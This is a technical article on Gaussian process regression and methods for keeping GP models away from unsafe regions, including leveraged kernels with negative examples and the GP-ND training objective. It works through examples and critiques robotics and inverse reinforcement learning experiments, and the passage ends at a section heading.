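# Keeping Gaussian process models out of known unsafe regions: negative examples, constraints and the limits of safety guarantees

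## Gaussian processes and the kinds of region they can be told to avoid

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians and engineers use it to learn an unknown function from few measurements, often tens or hundreds, and to put a margin of error on every prediction. Geostatisticians have used this method for decades under the name kriging. Most later work follows the textbook account in Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. The GP is close to a default in control engineering. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 papers that tuned controllers on real hardware and found only one that replaced the GP with another kind of model.

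People who fit Gaussian process models often know in advance something the function must not do. A robot's path must not cross a table, a density cannot fall below zero, and a reactor should stay under a certain temperature. The standard method has no way to include this knowledge. Researchers have proposed many ways to add it, which differ greatly in how much protection they provide.

### From prior to posterior

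A normal distribution describes one uncertain number by a mean and a variance. For several uncertain numbers, the multivariate normal adds a covariance for each pair, a measure of how far the two move together. A GP carries this over to functions: pick any finite set of inputs, and the function's values there have a joint normal distribution. Two ingredients fix the whole process. One is the prior mean, which modellers usually set to zero. The other is the kernel k(x, x'), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x'. A popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

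k(x, x') = η² exp(−(x − x')² / 2ℓ²)

The signal variance η² sets how far the function tends to deviate from its mean. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between two function values falls as their inputs move apart, so a short length scale produces wiggly functions and a long one produces smooth, slowly varying ones.

Real measurements carry noise, so the usual model takes each observation to be y = f(x) plus a normal error with variance σₙ². Conditioning the prior on N observations y at inputs X gives the posterior. At any new input x it is again normal, with the mean and variance that Swiler, Gulian and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Constrained Gaussian Process Regression*, write as:

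μ(x) = k(x, X) [K + σₙ²I]⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σₙ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

Here K is the N × N matrix of kernel values among the measured inputs, k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each of them, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The variance is the prior variance minus an amount that depends on how strongly the function's value at x is correlated with its values at the measured inputs.

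A single noiseless observation, f(0) = 1, with η = 1 and ℓ = 1, illustrates the formulas. The matrix K is then the number 1. At x = 1 the kernel value is exp(−½) = 0.607, so the posterior mean is 0.607 and the variance is 1 − 0.607² = 0.632. The standard deviation is 0.795, and a 95% interval for f(1) runs from about −0.95 to 2.17. At x = 3 the kernel value has fallen to 0.011, so the prediction is almost the same as the prior, which has mean 0 and variance 1.

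The variance formula does not include the observed value y. If the observation were f(0) = 5, five standard deviations from the prior mean, the mean at x = 1 would rise to 3.03, but the variance would still be 0.632. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026) conclude from this in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* that a GP's stated uncertainty can easily become unreliable where the GP is a poor model of the function. An alarming reading can increase the model's uncertainty nearby only if the hyperparameters change.

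### Choosing the hyperparameters

The hyperparameters, written θ, are the few numbers that set the kernel, the prior mean and the noise. For safety they matter a great deal. Suppose that in the example a negative value of f(1) would mean a failure. The same single observation then supports quite different estimates of the danger:

| Length scale ℓ | Mean at x = 1 | Variance at x = 1 | Probability that f(1) < 0 |
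|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.982 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.632 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.882 | 0.221 | 3% |

The standard way to choose is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model gives to the observed data after averaging over all the functions in the prior. For a zero prior mean, its logarithm is:

log p(y | X, θ) = −½ yᵀ[K + σₙ²I]⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σₙ²I| − (N/2) log 2π

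The first term rewards a good fit. The second, which contains the determinant of the matrix, penalises a model flexible enough to fit almost any data. The third is a constant.

In the one-point example, the log marginal likelihood cannot be used to choose the length scale. K equals 1 whatever ℓ is, so the log marginal likelihood is −1.42 in every row of the table, and the modeller's choice of ℓ determines whether the model gives a risk of 45% or 3%. More data help, though slowly at first. Stenger and colleagues warn that maximum likelihood estimates can be poor when observations are few, as they are early in a search on hardware. They recommend putting a prior on the hyperparameters and maximising the product of the prior and the marginal likelihood, which gives a maximum a posteriori estimate.

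The marginal likelihood can also have several peaks. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), an online textbook, describes a typical case in which one peak corresponds to a slowly varying function with heavy noise and the other to a quickly varying function with little noise, both of which can explain a jagged data set. An optimiser may settle on either, depending on where it starts, and the two can give different predictions between the data points.

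Even unlimited noiseless data may not determine the length scale. Pramanick and Karvonen proved that for some very smooth functions of one variable, the estimated length scale grows without limit as observations accumulate. For band-limited functions, which contain no frequencies above some ceiling, it grows at least in proportion to √(log n), where n is the number of points. That rate is slow (√(log n) doubles between n = 10 and n = 10,000), but it means that these functions have no single true length scale for the data to reveal. A length scale that is too long makes the model overconfident, which is more dangerous than underconfidence when someone relies on the model to avoid unsafe regions.

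### Why a data point cannot mean "not here"

*Obstacle-aware Gaussian Process Regression* (Shrivastava, 2024) distinguishes between positive and negative data pairs. A positive pair is an input x with a value y that the function should pass near. A negative pair is an input x̄ with a value ȳ that the function should stay away from. The same input may appear in both sets, since a path may need to be near one place and away from another at the same time. Ordinary GP regression accepts only positive pairs.

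The algebra shows why. Suppose the model currently predicts mean μ and variance σ² at some input, and a new observation y arrives there. The updated mean is

μ + [σ² / (σ² + σₙ²)] (y − μ)

The factor in square brackets lies between 0 and 1. Large noise can make it tiny but never negative, so an observation pulls the curve towards itself or hardly moves it, and cannot push it away. If someone entered an obstacle at height 0.6 as the data point (1, 0.6) in the example above, the curve would run straight into the obstacle, with no uncertainty at that point.

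The tails of the normal distribution are a separate obstacle. They never reach zero, so wherever the posterior variance is positive, the model assigns some probability to every interval of values, including forbidden ones. In the example, f(1) lands between 0.4 and 0.8 with a probability of about 20%. Better data can reduce that probability to one in a million, but not to zero. Garnett's textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* illustrates this with a function that must have a local maximum at a given input. The zero slope there is easy to impose because it is just another observation, but the negative second derivative is an inequality, and no GP is compatible with it.

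One workaround that needs no new theory is to surround the obstacle with positive pairs that lead the curve past it. Shrivastava objects that this gives the regression too much data to handle. Exact GP computation grows with the cube of the number of points, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times the work. Whoever places the extra points also has to decide which side of the obstacle the path will take, which is part of what the method was supposed to work out.

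### Three kinds of forbidden region

"Unsafe region" covers several different things in this literature, and a method built for one of them may be useless for another.

Some inputs may be off limits. In a worked example by Stenger and colleagues, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and the search for its best setting may try one gain only between −10 and −2. When the boundary is known, as it is here, a line of code can reject any candidate outside it before anyone runs the experiment, and the GP plays no part. If the boundary is unknown, safety becomes a second function g(x) that somebody has to measure, and the forbidden inputs are those where g falls below a threshold. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses the fraction of a network's users who get an adequate signal as an example of g.

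A one-sided bound requires f(x) to stay above or below some level. For example, density, viscosity and elastic modulus cannot be negative. A GP fitted to such a quantity can easily break the bound between data points. *Nonnegativity-Enforced Gaussian Process Regression* (Pensoneault, Yang and Zhu, 2020) demonstrates this with a test function that is positive everywhere. With seven training points on the interval from 0 to 1, the standard posterior mean fell below zero between about 0.65 and 0.85. A two-sided bound, such as one requiring a chemical concentration to lie between 0 and 1, belongs in the same category because the permitted values still form one unbroken interval.

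An obstacle in a robot's path creates an excluded band, with permitted values on either side. Shrivastava's opening example is an agent that must cross a room through a few fixed locations with a coffee table in between. Let x be the distance travelled and f(x) the sideways position. For the stretch of x beside the table, f(x) can lie to the left or right of the table but not in the positions it occupies. This split makes the band hard to condition on, since the average of a path to the left and a path to the right goes through the table. A negative pair marks one point inside the band, and a separate setting determines the width of the region to avoid.

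Swiler and colleagues note that a constraint on a GP typically has to hold at every point of a domain and for every function the process might produce, which means infinitely many conditions. Many methods therefore impose the constraint only at a finite set of points, without guaranteeing that it holds between them.

### Designed functions and measured functions

What a constraint can achieve depends on whether someone can choose the function being modelled, as a planner chooses a robot's path. *Continuous-time Gaussian process motion planning via probabilistic inference* (Mukadam, Dong and colleagues, 2017) represents a robot's trajectory as a GP over time and treats planning as inference about it. If the planner bends this curve away from a table, the robot's intended route changes too. This keeps the robot clear of the table, provided that the map shows the table in the right place and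 the robot follows its plan.

An engineer cannot choose a reactor's temperature in this way. Let f(x) in the earlier example be the safety margin of a reactor at setting x, with negative values meaning that it overheats. After one test at setting 0, the model with ℓ = 1 gives a 22% risk of overheating at setting 1. The engineer could constrain the model to nonnegative values, which would reduce the reported risk to zero. The reactor would behave as before, but the model would no longer warn that it might overheat.

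Constraints on measured functions can still be useful. Density cannot be negative, and a model that includes this fact contains more information than one that leaves it out. Pensoneault and colleagues repeated their experiment with 100 different training sets and found that the constrained model tended to have the lower error. "This reactor does not overheat", however, is a hope, and building it into the model makes it an assumption in later calculations. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell from the fitted model whether the constraint was justified.

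A single curve can serve both roles. *STEAP* (2018), short for simultaneous trajectory estimation and planning, uses the same GP formalism to estimate where a robot has been and plan where it should go next. An obstacle penalty on the future part of the curve steers the robot away from obstacles. If the robot has already hit a table, the same penalty on the past part only makes the estimate wrong.

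When a function is measured, we can choose only where to measure it. An engineer cannot decide how hot the reactor runs at setting 1, but can wait to try that setting until tests at 0.2 and 0.4 have reduced the uncertainty.

### Where avoidance can enter

A GP calculation has several stages, and researchers have found a way to insert avoidance at each of them.

- The kernel. Each data point can carry a number, its leverage, that sets whether it attracts the curve, repels it or has no effect.
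- The training objective. Pensoneault and colleagues accept only hyperparameters for which the posterior mean stays at least two standard deviations above zero at a list of chosen points. Shrivastava rewards the model for its distance from a small normal distribution centred on each negative pair, with KL divergence as the measure of distance. Under either scheme the posterior remains an ordinary GP, tails included.
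- The likelihood or the prior. *A Unifying Variational Framework for Gaussian Process Motion Planning* (2023) describes planners that treat "no collision" as if it were an observed event, which makes paths near obstacles improbable. For simple bounds, a modeller can instead pass the GP's output through a function that never leaves the permitted range.
- The posterior. Cutting away the forbidden values gives them probability zero at the points where the cut applies. What is left is no longer normal, and Swiler and colleagues concede that "constrained Gaussian process" is then strictly a misnomer.
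- The choice of the next test point. The algorithm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) leaves the model of the world free to predict danger and restricts the search. It tests only inputs whose lower confidence bound on every safety measure clears the required threshold, and it needs at least one input known to be safe to start from. Standard proofs for searches of this kind also assume a known limit on how complex the safety function is, which they express through a quantity called the RKHS norm.

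## Negative examples in the kernel

An ordinary observation pulls a GP's curve towards itself because nearby function values are positively correlated. A kernel that makes the correlation negative for chosen data points would reverse the pull. *Leveraged Non-Stationary Gaussian Process Regression for Autonomous Robot Navigation* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2015) presents such a kernel, designed to let a robot learn from examples of both what to do and what not to do. Each data point has a leverage γ between −1 and +1, where +1 marks a fully positive example, −1 a fully negative one, and 0 an example that should have no effect.

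### The leveraged kernel

The new kernel multiplies the squared-exponential kernel by a factor that depends only on the two leverages:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (1 − |γᵢ − γⱼ|) η² exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2ℓ²)

Two data points with the same leverage have a factor of 1, which leaves their covariance unchanged. If one has leverage +1 and the other −1, the factor is −1, so their values are strongly anticorrelated when their inputs are close and almost uncorrelated when they are far apart.

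Every prediction input gets γ = 1, so the covariance between a prediction and a data point of leverage γ is γ times the ordinary covariance. Suppose the prior mean is zero and there is one noiseless data point, with value ȳ. At that point's input, the posterior mean is γȳ and the posterior variance is η²(1 − γ²). For example, if γ = −0.5 and ȳ = 1, the posterior mean is −0.5 and the variance is three quarters of its prior value.

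A kernel must be positive semidefinite to be used in a GP. This means that for any finite set of inputs xᵢ and any weights aᵢ, the double sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) must not be negative, because it is the variance of a weighted sum of function values. A kernel with negative entries could easily violate this condition, so Choi and colleagues proved that theirs satisfies it.

The proof treats the leverage as an extra input, so the kernel is a product of a kernel on x and a kernel on γ. A product of two valid kernels is valid, and the squared-exponential part is known to be valid, so only 1 − |t| remains to be checked, where t = γᵢ − γⱼ lies between −2 and 2. Repeated with period 4, this function is a triangular wave whose Fourier coefficients are 0 for even n and 4/(n²π²) for odd n. None is negative, so the wave is a sum of cosines with nonnegative weights. Each cosine is a valid kernel because cos(cγᵢ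 − cγⱼ) = cos cγᵢ cos cγⱼ + sin cγᵢ sin cγⱼ, which turns the double sum into a sum of two squares. The paper proves the same result with Bochner's theorem, which links valid kernels to nonnegative Fourier transforms.

### Repulsion as reflection

In the robot experiments every leverage was either +1 or −1, and in that case the algebra collapses. The factor 1 − |γᵢ − γⱼ| is 1 for equal leverages and −1 for opposite ones, so it equals the product γᵢγⱼ. Let K be the ordinary kernel matrix and D the diagonal matrix with the leverages on its diagonal. The leveraged matrix is DKD, and since D is its own inverse,

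[DKD + σₙ²I]⁻¹ = D [K + σₙ²I]⁻¹ D

The row of covariances between a prediction at x and the data is k(x, X)D. Put both into the formula for the posterior mean and the neighbouring Ds cancel:

μ(x) = k(x, X)D · D [K + σₙ²I]⁻¹ D · y = k(x, X) [K + σₙ²I]⁻¹ (Dy)

This is ordinary GP regression on the outputs Dy, which are the original outputs with the sign of every negative example flipped. A negative pair (x̄, ȳ) therefore has the same effect as an ordinary data point (x̄, −ȳ). The Ds cancel in the variance formula. The marginal likelihood is the usual one with Dy in place of y, so the hyperparameters are also fitted as if the flipped values were real observations. The method takes as much computation as an ordinary GP with the same total number of points.

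With a nonzero prior mean m(x), the same steps put the data point at 2m(x̄) − ȳ, so the repulsion is a reflection of ȳ through the prior mean.

Two years later, the inventors published an equivalent derivation in *Scalable Robust Learning from Demonstration with Leveraged Deep Neural Networks* (Choi, Lee and Oh, 2017). They start from the penalised least-squares problem that the GP mean solves and find the same sign flip. They conclude that flipping the sign keeps the curve far from the negative data, but whether it does depends on how far the negative value lies from the prior mean and where the curve would go without the negative data.

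### When the reflection helps and when it harms

Take the small example from before, with f(0) = 1, no noise, a zero prior mean and η = ℓ = 1. Left alone, the curve passes through 0.607 at x = 1. Now let an obstacle sit at x = 1 and height ȳ, and enter it as a negative pair:

| Obstacle height ȳ | Curve at x = 1 with the negative pair | Clearance without the pair | Clearance with the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
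| 1 | −1 | 0.393 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.007 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.407 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.507 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.607 | 0 |

The method works as intended for the obstacle at 0.6, which the curve was about to hit and now misses widely. An obstacle at 0.1 pulls the curve to −0.1, much closer to the obstacle than it would have been without the negative example. An obstacle at exactly zero pulls the curve onto the obstacle. In general, if the unassisted prediction μ is positive, a noiseless negative pair reduces the clearance whenever ȳ lies between −μ and μ/3, a range that includes the prior mean.

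The clearance at x = 1 also doesn't show how the curve gets there. Suppose the obstacle is a table that fills the heights from 0.1 to 0.3 between x = 0.6 and x = 1.4. The unassisted path stays above the table and is still at a height of 0.375 at the far end. Marking the middle of the table, (1, 0.2), as a negative pair forces the path to reach −0.2 at x = 1. The previously safe path now enters the table from above just past x = 0.6 and comes out underneath near x = 0.75.

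If a path should be near 1 and away from 0.2 at the same x, the model receives the values 1 and −0.2 there. With equal, small noise on both, the predicted path is close to their average, 0.4, so the negative example has moved it towards the value it should avoid. Marking both edges of an obstacle can fail completely. If a table extends from −0.3 to 0.3, reflecting the edges only swaps them, and their average, 0, is in the middle of the table.

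The reflected target also depends on where the origin is placed. Suppose a table stands 0.6 m to the right of the centre line in a room four metres wide. If positions are measured from the centre line, the table's reflection is a target 0.6 m to the left, which is a reasonable place for a path. If they are measured from the left-hand wall, the table is at 2.6 m and its reflection is 2.6 m beyond that wall. A modeller can fix this by choosing the prior mean carefully, but that means deciding by hand where the path should go.

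An instruction to avoid one value at x = 1 gives little information about which other value to take, so the variance there should stay large. The leveraged model instead reduces it from 0.632 to zero, as a noiseless measurement would, whatever the value of ȳ. At x = 1.5 the variance falls from 0.895 to 0.151. This makes σ(x) a badly misleading measure of uncertainty about the function.

A separate collision check can catch these faults in a planned path, but in a model of a measured function they amount to invented data. If f is a reactor's safety margin and an engineer enters −0.5 at setting 1 as a value to avoid, the model treats this as a test at setting 1 that measured +0.5. The estimated risk of overheating at that setting then drops from 22% to zero, although nobody has run the reactor there.

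### Tests with pedestrians

The function in the 2015 tests was a robot's controller, which engineers are free to design. It takes the last few positions of an approaching pedestrian and returns a motion command. Choi and colleagues produced the training examples with a planner that samples possible motions. The planner steered the robot toward the goal and away from obstacles for the positive examples, and toward a collision with the nearest obstacle for the negative ones.

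In simulation, the robot had to reach a goal among one to six pedestrians, with 100 runs for each setting. An approach within 50 cm counted as a collision because the depth cameras on the real robot could not detect anything closer. The roboticists compared four training sets: 150 positive examples, 300 positive examples, 100 positive with 50 negative, and 200 positive with 100 negative. For the same total number of examples, the mixed sets led to fewer collisions. The set of 100 positive and 50 negative even did better than the 300 positive examples. Robots trained on the mixed sets took longer to arrive because they moved backwards to avoid people.

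The team then ran a Pioneer 3DX, a small wheeled robot, towards a goal five metres away while a pedestrian walked a fixed path towards it. The mixed set had 200 negative and 100 positive examples, reversing the ratio used in the simulations, while the ordinary controller had 300 positive examples.

| | Mixed examples | Positive examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 5.0% | 15.8% |
| Average minimum distance | 1,016 mm | 856 mm |
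| Average time moving backwards | 2.15 s | 1.74 s |

The paper describes the first row as a 68% reduction. It reports 20 experiments per scenario, so 5.0% is one collision. A rate of 15.8% fits three collisions in 19 runs. If the two controllers were equally safe, four collisions in 39 runs would still favour the mixed set at least this much about 28% of the time by chance. The robot trials are therefore weak evidence on their own, and most of the support comes from the simulations. The team also drove the robot through a corridor, a basement and a crowded school cafeteria, but these were demonstrations without a comparison.

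In the paper, the trained robot tended to reverse when a pedestrian approached, although all the negative examples had forward speeds because they involved driving at someone. Choi and colleagues read this as the controller applying the idea of what not to do. The reflection can also explain it, since a negative example with a forward speed of 0.5 m/s is equivalent to an ordinary instruction to drive at −0.5 m/s. Reflecting "drive at the pedestrian" gives a sensible manoeuvre here because zero speed means standing still. If the second part of the command is a turning rate, as is usual for robots of this type, an example of driving straight ahead has a turning rate of zero. Its reflection also has a turning rate of zero, so it cannot teach the robot to swerve.

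Because of this equivalence, an ordinary GP with the same settings would have issued the same commands if trained on the 100 positive examples and 200 examples of backing away. The mixed controller may therefore have been safer because it had these additional examples of backing away, which the positive-only controller never received in any form.

### Estimating the leverage of unknown demonstrators

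In the methods described so far, a person decides which examples are negative. But robots that learn from human demonstrations often have to use unlabelled recordings, some from experts and some from beginners. In *Robust Learning from Demonstration Using Leveraged Gaussian Processes and Sparse-Constrained Optimization* (2016), Choi, Lee and Oh proposed inferring the leverages from the data by treating them as hyperparameters and maximising the marginal likelihood.

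They first replaced the leverage factor with cos(π(γᵢ − γⱼ)/2), which is smooth. The old factor has a corner where two leverages are equal, which makes gradient-based optimisation awkward. The cosine is the first harmonic in the old factor's Fourier series, scaled up to an amplitude of 1. The two kernels agree when all leverages are +1 or −1, so the reflection holds for both.

Each data point has its own leverage, which makes too many to fit freely. The 2016 method therefore adds a penalty on the sum of |γᵢ − 1|, which keeps most leverages at exactly 1 and lets a few drop. It also restricts leverages to between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can remove a bad demonstration's influence but cannot make the model avoid it.

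Choi and colleagues tested the idea by reconstructing a map from sensor readings, some of which came from a different map. Averaged over 150 runs, the version with the penalty reconstructed the true map better than a version with no penalty, which smoothed the map too much, and one with a squared penalty, which left the false readings largely in place. They also used 50 short trajectories to teach a simulated vehicle to navigate. The method already earned more reward than its competitors when 5% of the trajectories came from a different task.

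The penalty also matters for safety because it determines which demonstrators the method treats as experts. Both versions of the kernel depend only on differences between leverages, so replacing every γ with 1 − γ leaves the marginal likelihood unchanged. The data can therefore show which demonstrators behave alike, but not which of them are the experts. The method assumes that the majority are good, so if most drivers in a collection were reckless, it would take the reckless ones as its standard.

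A leverage of zero removes an example entirely when all other leverages are +1 or −1. If another example at the same input has leverage 0.5, however, the original kernel gives the zero-leverage example a weight of −1/3 in a noiseless prediction, because the two examples are correlated.

The 2017 work applied leverage estimation to simulated driving on a track. Each batch held recordings from 20 drivers: 14 safe ones, three inexperienced ones who stuck to the right of the lane, and three aggressive ones who tried to hit the car in front. The estimated leverages were about 1 for the safe drivers, 0.5 for the inexperienced and 0 for the aggressive. Leverages could go down to −1, so the aggressive driving was modelled as unrelated to good driving and not as its opposite, even though trying to hit the car in front is about as clear a negative example as one could find. The reason may be that the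 controller returned the desired heading as a cosine and a sine. Negating "straight on" in this format gives a U-turn, and no safe driver in the data made one.

A leveraged GP trained on 4,000 demonstrations, with four distance and lane measurements as inputs, drove among stationary cars without a collision. An ordinary GP trained on the same demonstrations hit more cars as the number of cars grew. Much of the leveraged GP's benefit must have come from giving bad drivers less weight, since none of the three groups had a negative leverage.

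Choi, Lee and Oh (2019), in *Robust Learning from Demonstrations with Mixed Qualities Using Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, went further and estimated one leverage for each policy. They report that the resulting driving policy beat earlier methods in both safety and driving quality. Their model assumes that policies come from correlated GPs. They acknowledge that real driving policies do not, but say that the estimated leverages were still reasonable. According to Oh's lecture slides, *Leveraged Gaussian Process Regression*, the new fitting method splits each leverage into a positive and a negative part and penalises only the positive part, which allows more accurate estimates of negative leverages.

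### Negative demonstrations of a reward

Reflection makes more sense when the unknown function is a reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers which reward function would make someone's observed actions good choices. Experts rarely go near bad situations, so their demonstrations contain little information about how bad those situations are. A competent driver, for example, seldom shows how to recover from heading off the road.

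In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes* (2016), Lee, Choi and Oh add demonstrations from a negative demonstrator, whom they model as pursuing the expert's reward with its sign reversed and so seeking out the places the expert avoids. They argue that a person who tries to do well and fails is different, because a failed attempt may still contain much desirable behaviour.

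The experiments used a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects that determine the reward. The score is the value of the best possible behaviour minus the value of the learned behaviour, so lower is better. Each figure below is an average over eight runs. The columns differ in the share of negative demonstrations, and the last one shows the standard GP method with the same number of demonstrations, all positive.

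| Demonstrations | 10% negative | 30% negative | 50% negative | Standard GP method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 640 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

With a 30% share, 160 demonstrations gave a gap of 0.12, smaller than the 0.17 that the standard method gave with 320 positive demonstrations. This advantage disappeared at 640 demonstrations. The 50% share did worse than the standard method at four of the seven sample sizes. Its scores also vary erratically (0.17, then 0.43, then 0.23), which suggests that the results in the table are still very noisy after eight runs.

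The simulation also favoured the method, because Lee and colleagues generated the negative demonstrations from the exact reverse of the true reward. People who show a robot what not to do are unlikely to be so consistent. Still, the assumption suits rewards better than paths. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour in this grid unchanged, so the position of zero matters less than it does for a table's position in a room.

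### The neural-network version and later use

The cost of exact GP computation limited the 2017 team to 4,000 demonstrations. Their derivation of the sign flip offered a way out, because any regression method can learn from flipped outputs. They trained a neural network f to minimise the average of

|γᵢ| (f(xᵢ) − γᵢyᵢ)²

plus a penalty on large weights. A fully negative example enters with its sign reversed and an example with zero leverage drops out. The special kernel has disappeared from the prediction step, though the method still needs it to estimate the leverages.

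With the four basic inputs, the network did worse than the leveraged GP when both were trained on the same 4,000 demonstrations, but it caught up when trained on 20,000. With seven inputs, including distances to the cars behind, the network trained on 20,000 demonstrations had fewer collisions and kept to its lane better. Choi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the larger training set.

Related work soon moved away from repulsion. *Task Agnostic Robust Learning on Corrupt Outputs by Correlation-Guided Mixture Density Networks* (2018) still judges training data by their correlation with a target distribution. Its network predicts a mixture of distributions, the first of which is reserved for the target, and gives a larger variance to those that have little correlation with the target. This reduces the influence of uninformative data.

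The leveraged GP itself is now mostly of historical interest. Korea University's research portal recorded 26 Scopus citations for the 2019 journal article and three for *Scalable robust learning from demonstration with leveraged deep neural networks*. One of its inventors, Oh, teaches the method in a robot learning course and recommends negative examples in the slides as a way to speed up learning and make intelligent systems more socially acceptable. The newest reference in the slides is from 2019. Outside the group, Shrivastava used the method as a baseline in 2024 and called its fit erratic.

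## Negative examples in the training objective

The leveraged kernel turns each negative example into an ordinary data point in a different place. Shrivastava's method instead keeps the standard GP formulas and uses negative pairs only during training, to choose the hyperparameters. The method first appeared in 2021 as GP-NC, for "negative constraints", and is called GP-ND, for "negative datapairs", in the December 2024 version.

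### The objective

Each negative pair (x̄, ȳ) gets a small normal distribution q, with mean ȳ and standard deviation σneg. The GP's own prediction at x̄ is another normal distribution, p, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training should fit the positive pairs and also make p very different from q. KL divergence measures the difference, and for two normal distributions it is

KL(p‖q) = log(σneg/σ) + [σ² + (μ − ȳ)²] / 2σneg² − ½

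This is zero when p and q are identical and has no upper limit. The quantity in square brackets is the expected squared distance between the predicted value and ȳ. It grows when the mean moves away from ȳ, but also when the prediction becomes more uncertain.

GP-ND looks for the θ that minimises

−log p(y | X, θ) − w log KL(p‖q)

The first term is the negative log marginal likelihood of the positive pairs. The weight w (β in the paper) sets how much avoidance matters relative to a good fit.

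Shrivastava takes the logarithm because an unlimited reward can disrupt the gradient updates and draw training away from the positive pairs. With the logarithm, doubling the divergence always adds 0.69w to the reward, whether the divergence goes from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. The push away from q therefore weakens as p moves further from it. Close to q, the logarithm strengthens the push, and the penalty for an exact match is infinite because the logarithm falls without limit as the divergence approaches zero.

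With several obstacles this barrier can disappear, because the objective takes a single logarithm of the divergence for all the negative pairs together. If the predictions at those inputs are independent, that divergence is the sum of the individual ones. Suppose a path avoids nine obstacles, with a divergence of 50 each, and matches q exactly at the tenth. The total is 450, and avoiding the tenth obstacle equally well would raise it to 500. With w = 3, this would add only 3 log(500/450), or 0.32, to the objective, so the objective would fall if the change reduced the log likelihood of the positive pairs by more than that. Taking the logarithm for each pair separately would restore the barrier.

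### The alternating algorithm

Training repeats two updates until θ settles:

1. Change θ to lower the negative log marginal likelihood of the positive pairs.
2. Predict at the negative inputs with the new θ, then change θ again to raise w log KL(p‖q).

Shrivastava found that alternating in this way gave more stable values of θ than minimising the combined objective directly.

The second update has no optimum, so it has to be stopped early. Increasing the signal variance η² makes predictions at untested inputs more uncertain, which raises the divergence without bound. Only the positive pairs limit η. For N noiseless positive pairs and a fixed length scale, the negative log likelihood grows like N log η when η is large, while the reward grows like 2w log η. The combined objective therefore has a finite optimum only if N > 2w, which is easy to satisfy with hundreds of positive pairs and w =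 3. But some software divides the log likelihood by N, which changes the condition to w < ½. With w = 3, the result would then depend on when training stopped.

The paper's formula for the log marginal likelihood also has a sign error that needs correcting before the method is implemented. The data-fit term has a plus sign, so maximising the formula would reward a bad fit. *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points* (Wang, Pleiss and colleagues, 2019) gives the term with its usual minus sign.

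### A few numbers for every obstacle

When GP-ND uses an exact GP, its covariance matrix is computed from only the positive pairs. The posterior formulas are the same as in ordinary regression on these pairs, so the negative pairs can change a prediction only by changing θ. For a squared-exponential kernel with a constant prior mean, θ consists of four numbers: the signal variance, length scale, noise variance and prior mean.

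This avoids two faults of the leveraged kernel, which treats a negative pair as an invented measurement that removes the uncertainty at x̄, and which predicts a value between a positive and a negative pair at the same input. It also means that an exact GP-ND produces the same curve as an ordinary GP with the same θ, so a modeller could find that curve by trying many values of θ and checking each result for collisions.

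The drawback is that four numbers have to serve every obstacle. The worked examples from here to the end of the discussion of sparse models follow from the formulas and do not appear in Shrivastava's paper. Take the earlier datum f(0) = 1, with no noise, a prior mean of zero and η = 1, and put an obstacle at x = 1 and height 0.6 with σneg = 0.1. Changing η would alter only the uncertainty, which leaves the length scale as the one way to move the curve:

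| Length scale ℓ | Mean at x = 1 | Distance of the mean from 0.6 | KL divergence | Chance that f(1) is within 0.2 of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.465 | 57.1 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.007 | 29.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.882 | 0.282 | 13.0 | 28% |

The curve with ℓ = 1 runs into the obstacle, yet its divergence is more than twice that of the curve with ℓ = 2, which passes 0.28 above the obstacle. The divergence correctly ranks the three settings by how likely a random draw from the GP is to land near the obstacle. But a robot that follows the mean path would do better with ℓ = 2 than ℓ = 1.

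A single data point has the same likelihood for every length scale, so the likelihood does not counteract the effect of the negative pair, and training would shorten ℓ as far as the software allows. The curve would still pass through 1 at x = 0 but would drop back to the prior mean almost at once on both sides. The model would therefore lose what it had learned about x = −1 as well, even though the obstacle is on the right.

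Adding more positive pairs limits such changes but doesn't make them local. A constraint can have a large effect on θ. In an experiment in *Gaussian Process Regression for Binned Data* (2018), requiring the function to stay nonnegative cut the fitted length scale from 10.37 to 4.36.

Some layouts have no solution while the prior mean stays at zero. For example, one table at x = 1 could fill the heights from −0.5 to 0.5, and another at x = −1 the heights from 0.5 to 1.5. A path could go over the first table and under the second. But with the datum at x = 0 and a prior mean of zero, the GP's mean has the same height at −1 and 1 for every length scale, and that height lies between 0 and 1, so the path always hits one of the tables. A prior mean of 3 with a short length scale would take it over both, but no setting can take it over one and under the other, because the curve is always symmetric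 about x = 0. Planners such as the one in *CAST* (2026) put each obstacle into the posterior, where it can bend the path nearby and leave the rest almost unchanged.

Negative pairs are most likely to help when several values of θ fit the positive pairs about equally well. If the marginal likelihood has two peaks of similar height, and the curve at one of them runs through an obstacle, a small reward for avoidance could be enough to favor the other peak. This benefit shrinks as positive data accumulate, because each new positive pair adds a term to the log likelihood while the reward remains a single logarithm.

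### High divergence without avoidance

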